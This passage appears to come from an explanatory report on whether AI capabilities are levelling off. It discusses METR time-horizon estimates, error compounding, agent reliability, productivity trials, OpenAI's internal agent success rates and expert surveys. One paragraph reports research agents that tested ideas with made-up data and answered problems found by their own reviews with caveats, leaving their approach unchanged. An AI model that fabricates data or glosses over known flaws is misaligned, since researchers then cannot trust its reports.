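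The published error margins are wide. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the tasks as nearly saturated. A trend through many models is more reliable than any single estimate because some of the errors cancel out. But if the human times for long tasks are all too high or all too low, the estimates for every recent model will be off in the same direction.

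The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks determined the result in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, and that most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning work. OpenAI openly trains its models for both. If a company trains for these tasks, its models' time horizons will lengthen faster than the models improve at other work, though the post doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

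METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week on software tasks may have a horizon of minutes on another kind of work.

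In November 2026 METR published a new round of results with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longer tasks should make measurements of horizons above 16 hours more trustworthy, but timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, so METR will probably still rely heavily on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

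The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results can't show whether the models' judgment has plateaued, because METR would have to repeat the same tasks on later models to see a trend.

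### Small models that overtake large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses test scores to make a different argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She points out that small models now often beat much larger ones on public tests. If bigger models are not reliably better, developers who keep adding parameters and computing power are relying on a relationship that no longer holds.

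Small models do sometimes outscore larger ones, but such comparisons often set a new small model against an old large one. The new model benefits from better data and training methods, so its higher score shows that methods have improved. To find out whether size still helps, researchers have to compare small and large models from the same period.

Zhang and colleagues used thousands of open models to estimate, for each model size and date, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. The table shows their estimates for models with 13 billion parameters on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

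| Test | Best 13B models, earliest | Best 13B models, latest | What the formula gives for 70B models, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 98% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 71% |

They conclude that whether Hooker's claim holds depends on the test. Small models have nearly caught up in mathematics, but larger models keep a clear advantage in knowledge. This makes sense because a model needs room to store facts but can learn a method of reasoning from a modest number of examples.

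The last column, which applies the fitted formula to a larger model (taking its logarithms as natural), suggests another explanation. In the formula, extra size multiplies the odds of a right answer by more in mathematics than in knowledge, but it adds only 4 percentage points in mathematics because the small models already score close to the maximum. Larger models might again be well ahead on a harder mathematics test. The formula also gives size a greater effect in the latest period than in the earliest on both tests, whereas one would expect a smaller effect if scaling were ceasing to help.

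The study's estimates come from models that other people built, so an apparent effect of size may reflect other differences, such as a larger budget for good data. The study is also limited to open models, most of which are well behind the leading companies' best.

Hooker's claim is stronger if she means that computing alone has become a poor guide to ability. Zhang and colleagues found that the best mathematics scores for a given amount of pretraining computing kept rising from one period to the next. On four of their six tests, however, the best scores for a given amount barely changed, and developers who wanted better results mostly had to use more computing. Scaling was still the main source of progress on those tests, at least among open models.

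### Whether ordinary chat answers have levelled off

Most people use chat models for everyday questions and writing, not research mathematics. The answers they get have plausibly improved less in recent years. Once two models both explain a tax form correctly, that task is saturated in the same sense as FrontierMath Tier 4. The newer model can't be more correct, so a reader can prefer its answer only for its style or length.

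*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer direct evidence of a ceiling. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 people put 62 open-ended questions to ten chat products and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched an expert's reference answer. The paper converts these ratings into a "deviation", where 0% is a perfect match and 100% the worst possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a deviation of 47% and Gemini 3 Flash 49%. The other eight, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, all fell between 78% and 81%, which the paper calls a "convergent fidelity ceiling".

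The study can't show that progress has levelled off, because it tested each product in one period and included no earlier models. Competitors could have similar scores at one time even if all of them were improving rapidly. The supposed ceiling is also near the bottom of the scale. A deviation of 80% means an average rating of 1.8, slightly below "mostly unfaithful", whereas random ratings would give a deviation of 50%.

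Such low ratings are hard to believe as a measure of quality, because they would mean that GPT-5.2's answers to mathematics questions mostly missed the substance. The ratings may be low partly because each question had only one reference answer, so a correct answer that took a different approach could get a low rating. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge this and say their measure does not capture absolute correctness.

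The way they collected the ratings raises more doubts. Participants pasted the questions into each product themselves and later rated the answers with the names removed, so they may have recognised some of them. Each volunteer spent about 60 unpaid hours collecting and rating 620 answers, or about six minutes per answer. The ratings also had almost no relationship to any automatic measure of similarity between the answer and the reference. Aledhari and colleagues take this as proof that people notice something software misses. But it could equally mean that people weren't rating how closely the two texts agree, since one would expect such ratings to have at least a modest relationship to the automatic measures.

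Chatbot Arena gives better evidence of whether gains are levelling off. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one used for chess players turns the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. If each year's best model won only slightly more than half the votes against the previous year's best, ordinary users would be seeing little improvement. But Aledhari and colleagues point out that fluency and formatting influence such votes. Voters also can't reward a better answer to a medical or legal question if they don't know which answer is right.

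A flat trend in such votes could therefore have several causes, including a real plateau, questions that are too easy, and voters who can't see the difference. Researchers could tell these apart by giving each year's models the same set of everyday requests, keeping an old model in the comparison, and having specialists rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Without results like these, the idea that models have levelled off at ordinary chat but not at hard tasks remains a reasonable guess.

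## How reliably models finish long tasks and real work

A chat model that completes a task once may fail when asked to repeat it, or when the task is part of a real project. On METR's tests, reliability has improved about as fast as peak ability, with no sign of a plateau. But nobody has good measurements of success rates above 95%, and OpenAI's agents, working without help, still complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers give them. In the best-known trial of people using AI, programmers worked more slowly with it, and two later trials found no clear gain, though all three began in 2025.

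### How small errors add up

The tables for the 20-token task and the Tower of Hanoi both assumed that each step has the same chance of going wrong, whatever came before, and that one wrong step ruins the whole task. If that chance is e and the task has n steps, the chances of getting each step right multiply, so:

success on the whole task = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate per step would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. To have the same chance of success on tasks ten times as long, it would need an error rate about a tenth as high.

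Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in talks in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". He treated each token as a step and assumed that an answer can't recover from a wrong one. With a 1% chance of error per token, a model would almost never write a correct answer of 1,000 tokens. Chat models routinely write correct answers of that length, so either their error rate per token is tiny or many errors do no lasting harm, and probably both. A writer can replace most words in an answer without making it wrong, and reasoning models often correct their own mistakes.

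If a model corrects nine out of ten of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is still only 37%, so correcting errors makes longer tasks possible but doesn't remove the limit on their length.

Regular checks can help more. If a model gets each ten-step block right 90% of the time, and a perfect checker sends back every block with an error, the model always finishes eventually and needs only about 11% more steps on average. Even if the checker misses one bad block in ten, the model completes 100 steps correctly 90% of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves a more general result about a perfect checker that steps in occasionally. Real checkers are imperfect, and for much office work the only checker is a person.

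Some evidence suggests that models have become better at correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, and found that o1 adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating an action that had already failed. The agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to look for information. LeCun's formula is therefore correct when errors are independent and permanent, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on models that can check their work.

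### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The same reasoning leads to a simple model of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing during every minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, which equals its 50% time horizon h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is:

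success = (1/2)^(t/h)

In Ord's model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model predicts an 80% chance of success, is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

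Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours and 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Noise could explain much of the difference. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon starts at 1 hour and 49 minutes, and a model with that horizon would have a predicted 80% horizon of 35 minutes. The kind of training may also matter. *How to game the METR plot* found that most of the longer tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, so a model trained heavily in those areas could succeed at some long tasks while still failing shorter ones of other kinds.

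Another possibility is that the failure rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use to study survival:

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the overall failure rate and κ sets how that rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the agent gets further into the task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, from 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

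| Assumption | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | 93 minutes |
| κ = 0.6, at the low end for leading models | 44 minutes |
| κ = 0.37, as for people | 14 minutes |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes |

Matching METR's estimate requires a κ of about 0.48, which is between the values for models and people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. But he was puzzled that Hamilton's fit gave Opus 4.5 much the same κ as other models. Part of the explanation may be that Hamilton added Opus 4.5 after METR released new data in early 2026, while the 27-minute figure came from the original suite.

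A curve can fall this way even if agents don't get steadier as they work. If half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 20 hours, with a constant failure rate in each group, the mix has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a 50% horizon of just under two hours, a ratio of 0.18. The curve falls because successes on short tasks come from both groups, while nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easier one. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

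Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of data on success against task length can show whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Any of the three could produce curves like METR's if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same task can help show how much difficulty varies. Two attempts will both succeed 25% of the time if an agent has a 50% chance on every task of a given length, but 50% of the time if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that METR's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

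On METR's original data, Zhao's estimates for five frontier models are evidence against the failure rate falling as a task goes on. On the larger data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao's method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which can't be tested with these data. Still, Hamilton's claim that agents "get better over time" within a task looks doubtful, although his curve describes the overall results well.

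*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) claims the opposite, that failures speed up as a task continues, but its arithmetic needs caution. It projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step. A single agent with that reliability would succeed about 2% of the time. Averaging over agents with very different error rates could produce a figure like 42%, but that average would be a poor forecast for any one agent.

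### Consistency from one attempt to the next

Agents with the same average score can also give users different experiences. Suppose two agents both score 90%. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Someone who gives the first agent the same task every working day has only a 59% chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure. Someone using the second agent can learn which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those.

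Researchers measure this kind of consistency by the share of tasks on which all of k attempts succeed, whereas the measure used for reasoning training counts a task if any attempt succeeds. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao reports, applied the stricter measure to METR's data with four attempts. The task length at which all four succeed half the time was, on average, about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At that ratio, a four-hour horizon would fall to about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

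*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is whether an agent still works when conditions change, for example when someone rewords a request or a tool breaks. Predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. In the paper's tests of 14 models, recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This result is less encouraging than METR's, partly because the paper measures more than whether agents complete tasks.

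The harm from failures can matter more than their number. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If 99 failures cost $10 each and one costs $100,000, the average failure costs about $1,010, almost all of it from the one expensive failure, which a short trial would probably miss. The survey also warns that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks, time limit and judge, so buyers who need reliability should test agents on the work they want done.

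Some inconsistency comes from prompts that leave out information needed to determine the desired answer. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about that answer that the prompt can remove. If there are eight equally likely answers and the prompt narrows them to two, it supplies two of the three bits needed to identify the right one, so the ceiling is two-thirds. A larger model can't raise the ceiling, but the user can by adding the missing information. Sometimes that information doesn't exist, such as which of two good endings a particular reader will prefer.

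The theorem is about matching one particular answer, so it is little help in predicting how often a model will write an acceptable essay, since many different essays would be acceptable. Majumdar cites as evidence writing tests that show high saturation well below the maximum score. But he measures saturation with an index from Akhtar and colleagues, which rises whenever the leading models have similar scores, whatever the reason. A weakness shared by all the models, or inconsistent grading, could be holding their scores down.

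### Whether reliability has kept up with peak ability

In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If both keep doubling at the same rate, newer models will become steadily more reliable at tasks of any given length, even though the 80% horizon will remain several times shorter.

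Later results are uneven but broadly similar. At the end of 2025, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would have looked like a stall in reliability. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026, 16 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 14 months earlier. That is one doubling every three and a half months, close to METR's recent doubling time for the 50% horizon. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

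Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR also concedes in its paper that it could not measure horizons at 95% with confidence. This is difficult because high success rates take many tests to confirm. To be 95% sure that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no failures, while METR's original suite had 170 tasks of very different lengths.

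Without such tests, the answer depends on the formula used. For a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord reports that METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does, although both fit the existing data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 very easy tasks to tell the two curves apart.

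Under Ord's original model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That lag is between three and four years at one doubling every seven months, or less than two years at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months. It would be longer if the failure rate is higher on short tasks than the model assumes. A company that needs 99% reliability could therefore see little benefit for years, even though the 50% horizon is rising steeply and the models have not plateaued.

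### Why tests overstate success at work

METR has said that its tasks are easier for models than real work of the same length. Its January 2026 note explains that companies can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning. To build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate the models' ability, METR would have to make more realistic training tasks than the companies do. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of an existing project. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that in most workplaces, goals can change along the way and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

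Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these differences make the chart nearly worthless. METR had scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as unclear feedback and competition with other agents. On the messier half of the tasks that took people at least a minute, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. This is a fair complaint about the level of ability, but METR found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves, so the messier tasks gave no sign of a plateau either. The newest model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

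*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

The agents could do the engineering but showed poor judgment. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after weak tests, some using made-up data. When their own automatic reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, many of the failures the reviewers describe, such as ignoring limits on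 length, don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept each result. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents were therefore far from replacing freelancers in 2025, even though they already scored well on many tests. The launch results don't cover the models of late 2026.

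### Trials of people using AI

Randomized trials instead test whether people work better when they have AI. The best known is METR's early-2025 trial, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

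The result is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the developers knew their projects so well that a model had little to add. The plausible increase in time also ranged widely, from 2% to 39%.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included zero. METR did not trust these figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Those missing tasks probably made the measured gain too small. Developers were slower with AI in the first trial and probably faster in the follow-up, which suggests that the tools improved within the year,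 though the trial can't show by how much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on another trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through a series of hands-on biology tasks in the summer of 2025. Half could use chat models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Only four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the core series. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. The group with chat models did better on four out of five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that its members were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

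Both trials measured what happens when a person has to understand, check and carry out a model's suggestions. A simple calculation shows why this can cancel the benefit. Suppose that instructing the model and checking its work takes a share c of the time the person would need to do the task alone. If the model succeeds with probability p, and the person has to do the whole task again when it fails, the time saved is:

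saving = p − c

If checking a model's work takes 20% as long as doing the task alone, a model that succeeds 46% of the time saves the person 26% of their time on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 60%. If checking takes 40% as long and the model succeeds only 20% of the time, the person loses 20%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore turn a loss into a gain. Checking takes a relatively large share of the time for someone who already knows the work well, because they can do the task quickly alone.

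### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies now publish data on how often agents complete tasks for their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives success rates from January to July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

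OpenAI published new figures in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differ widely by the kind of work, as the report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show:

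| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

These figures are among the best evidence about real work, but they don't come from an experiment. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would exaggerate progress, or started to delegate harder ones, which would hide some of it.

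Naam converts the companies' data to time horizons. At 80% success, he gets about 9 minutes at Google, from a single set of figures published with Gemini 4 Argon, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart using general ability scores are roughly six hours for Google (41 times his figure) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his figure).

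Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If this difference accounted for a full factor of ten, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold, or less than two doublings. The rest would come from the untidiness of real work and from errors in the estimates. METR had said in a January note, before Naam's post, that its tasks would overestimate performance at work, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the gap and whether it is growing.

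OpenAI's November figures support Naam on growth at 80%, but they show faster growth at lower success rates. A curve of METR's type through the two published points for each month, treating the task groups as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
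| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.6-fold |

The 80% row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those the curve is based on. If the pattern is right, OpenAI's agents learned to complete many more long tasks some of the time, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely changed. That would mean reliability did not keep up with peak ability inside OpenAI in 2026, although it did on METR's tests. Differences between kinds of work may explain this. If agents rarely succeed at some kinds of task, even short ones, their average success rate can't reach 80% until they get better at those kinds.

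Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful to researchers. In an OpenAI poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They also complained that agents lacked research judgment and sometimes produced "AI slop". According to TechRadar, work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct, so checking remains a burden.

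Mowshowitz reports that METR judged that AI doing research had probably caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, a much more optimistic conclusion than Naam reached about OpenAI. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. The two findings are compatible with low success rates on long tasks, because people can run many agents at once and pick out the successes.

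### Weak models and slow organisations

If AI brings a company little benefit, the models may be too unreliable or the company may not have learned to use them. The National argues for the second explanation. It cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that 88% of organisations reported using AI but agent use was below 10% in almost every business function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by only 5.7%. Weak productivity figures from that period are therefore poor evidence of what the models could do.

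The article also uses METR's developer trial, but the trial fits this explanation badly because the developers worked on their own tasks, chose how to use the tools and needed no manager's permission to change their routine. If they were slower, the cause was more likely the models of early 2025, their own inexperience with the tools, or the time it took to check the output.

OpenAI is a better test, because few organisations could be readier to use agents. It builds the models itself, and by October 2026 its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. But its agents completed only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. An ordinary company could gain a lot by reorganising around the work agents already do well, such as monitoring and analysis. It would have to wait for better models, or better ways of checking their output,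 before using agents for work like the tasks OpenAI's agents didn't complete.

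## Expert surveys and earlier predictions

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, about three-quarters doubted that scaling current approaches would produce human-level AI, though a researcher can doubt this without expecting a plateau. Experts' forecasts also have a mixed record. Forecasting panels have mostly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, while some company leaders and writers of scenarios about rapid AI progress expected too much too soon.

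### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on 17 research topics (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). In a survey for the report (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

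News coverage made the question sound narrower than it was. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, and TechSpot says the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. The original wording covers every current approach to AI and does not specify whether reasoning training counts as scaling. A respondent with high hopes for reasoning models could have answered "unlikely" because they considered that training a new approach. Someone could also expect large improvements every year and still doubt that they will add up to AGI. So although the result is good evidence that these researchers had doubts about AGI, it does little to show that they expected progress to slow.

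The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America, The Decoder reports. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says another 19%, or about 90 people, worked at companies. Even if only half of those 90 were doubtful, the total would still reach 76% if 82% of the other respondents were doubtful. Universities and the companies that build the models could therefore disagree widely without the overall figure showing it.

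The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any of the 2026 models. Their answers reflect what researchers thought when OpenAI's base models had barely improved for two years.

### Surveys that asked for dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

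The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert saw a 50% chance of it by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put that date at 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

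Such dates are a poor basis for planning because small changes in a question's wording can move them by decades, and they also shift from one survey to the next. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question a year before.

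### What Stanford's AI100 panel concluded

Stanford's AI100 study relies on a small panel rather than a poll of researchers. Smith explains that the panel answers 12 standing questions and compares its answers with those of the panel five years earlier. The 2026 panel had 12 members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, and included Sara Hooker, who argues that scaling is losing its value. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel describes cost as the limit on computing. Anthropic published its training losses after the panel's report, so the panel can't have used them. The panel had probably finished writing before OpenAI published its own training losses.

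The panel's look back at 2021 is a reason for caution about any claimed limit. The panel lists mathematics and software development among the fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article, describes a 2021 report's prediction that AI was unlikely to develop common-sense reasoning, and presents models such as ChatGPT as disproving it. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) lists the subjects of Wooldridge's November 2026 talk on the study, which include why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The panel also warns that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it."

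### Why some researchers expect a limit

The best-known critics disagree about what language models lack. Marcus thinks that neural networks trained on examples will stay unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that developers need to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he pointed out that scaling laws are observed patterns that might not last, and that larger models had become more fluent without becoming much more truthful. The false answers described earlier, and the errors caused by irrelevant details in the kiwi problem, support his worry about reliability. But a chat model that writes and runs a program is already partly the kind of hybrid he recommends, so both he and his opponents can cite its successes as evidence.

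LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In 2024 he compared a model's training text with what a child sees by the age of four, after about 16,000 waking hours (58 million seconds). If two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry ten bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth as much.

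This comparison depends heavily on the assumed rate. In later talks LeCun used one byte a second and a larger body of text, which made the two amounts roughly equal. Much of the data from the eyes is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The byte count is therefore weak support for his view. His better argument is that a system that acts in the world has to predict the effects of its actions, and he is working on "world models" that learn to do this from video and other sensory data.

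Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He likened today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

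That would explain why models can do well on tests and still disappoint at work. Sutskever still expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, so he isn't forecasting stagnation. Anthropic's claim that better methods now matter more than the size of a training run fits his emphasis on research. But those methods improved base models without replacing the basic approach, so a return to research need not mean abandoning language models.

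In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that models may keep improving, but argue that the effects will still take decades because people have to build useful products, test them and reorganise their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents much faster than that, but they face few of the legal and safety constraints that hospitals do. On this view, test scores can rise steeply for a long time while productivity figures stay weak.

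### Why others expect continued or faster gains

Optimists can accept most of these criticisms and still expect rapid progress. Their strongest evidence is that when one source of improvement has weakened, developers have found others. The ability scores of OpenAI's models rose sharply between GPT-4o and o3 even though its base models had stalled, and the base models then improved again in 2026. Many weaknesses are also matters of degree, since a model that makes fewer mistakes per step can finish longer tasks without any new kind of reasoning.

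*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, adds a feedback loop. In the scenario, AI that codes better than the best human programmers arrives in March 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that AI far beyond human ability follows within about a year. The rough estimates of research productivity discussed earlier suggest that the loop was probably too weak for this in 2026. Developers also have only a short record of replacing text or computing with better methods, and their past success doesn't guarantee that they will manage it again.

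People on both sides have a stake in the answer. Companies raise money on expectations of rapid progress, while Sutskever and LeCun both run ventures based on the idea that something new is needed. Academic researchers can't afford the largest training runs, which may make other approaches more attractive to them. These interests are a reason to check how well people's earlier predictions turned out.

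### How dated predictions turned out

The table grades some well-known predictions against what had happened by November 2026. It isn't a fair sample of either side's record, because people remember the boldest predictions best.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters hired by Jacob Steinhardt (2021): the best model will score about 13% on the MATH test by June 2022 | A much higher or lower score | Refuted: Google's Minerva scored 50% |
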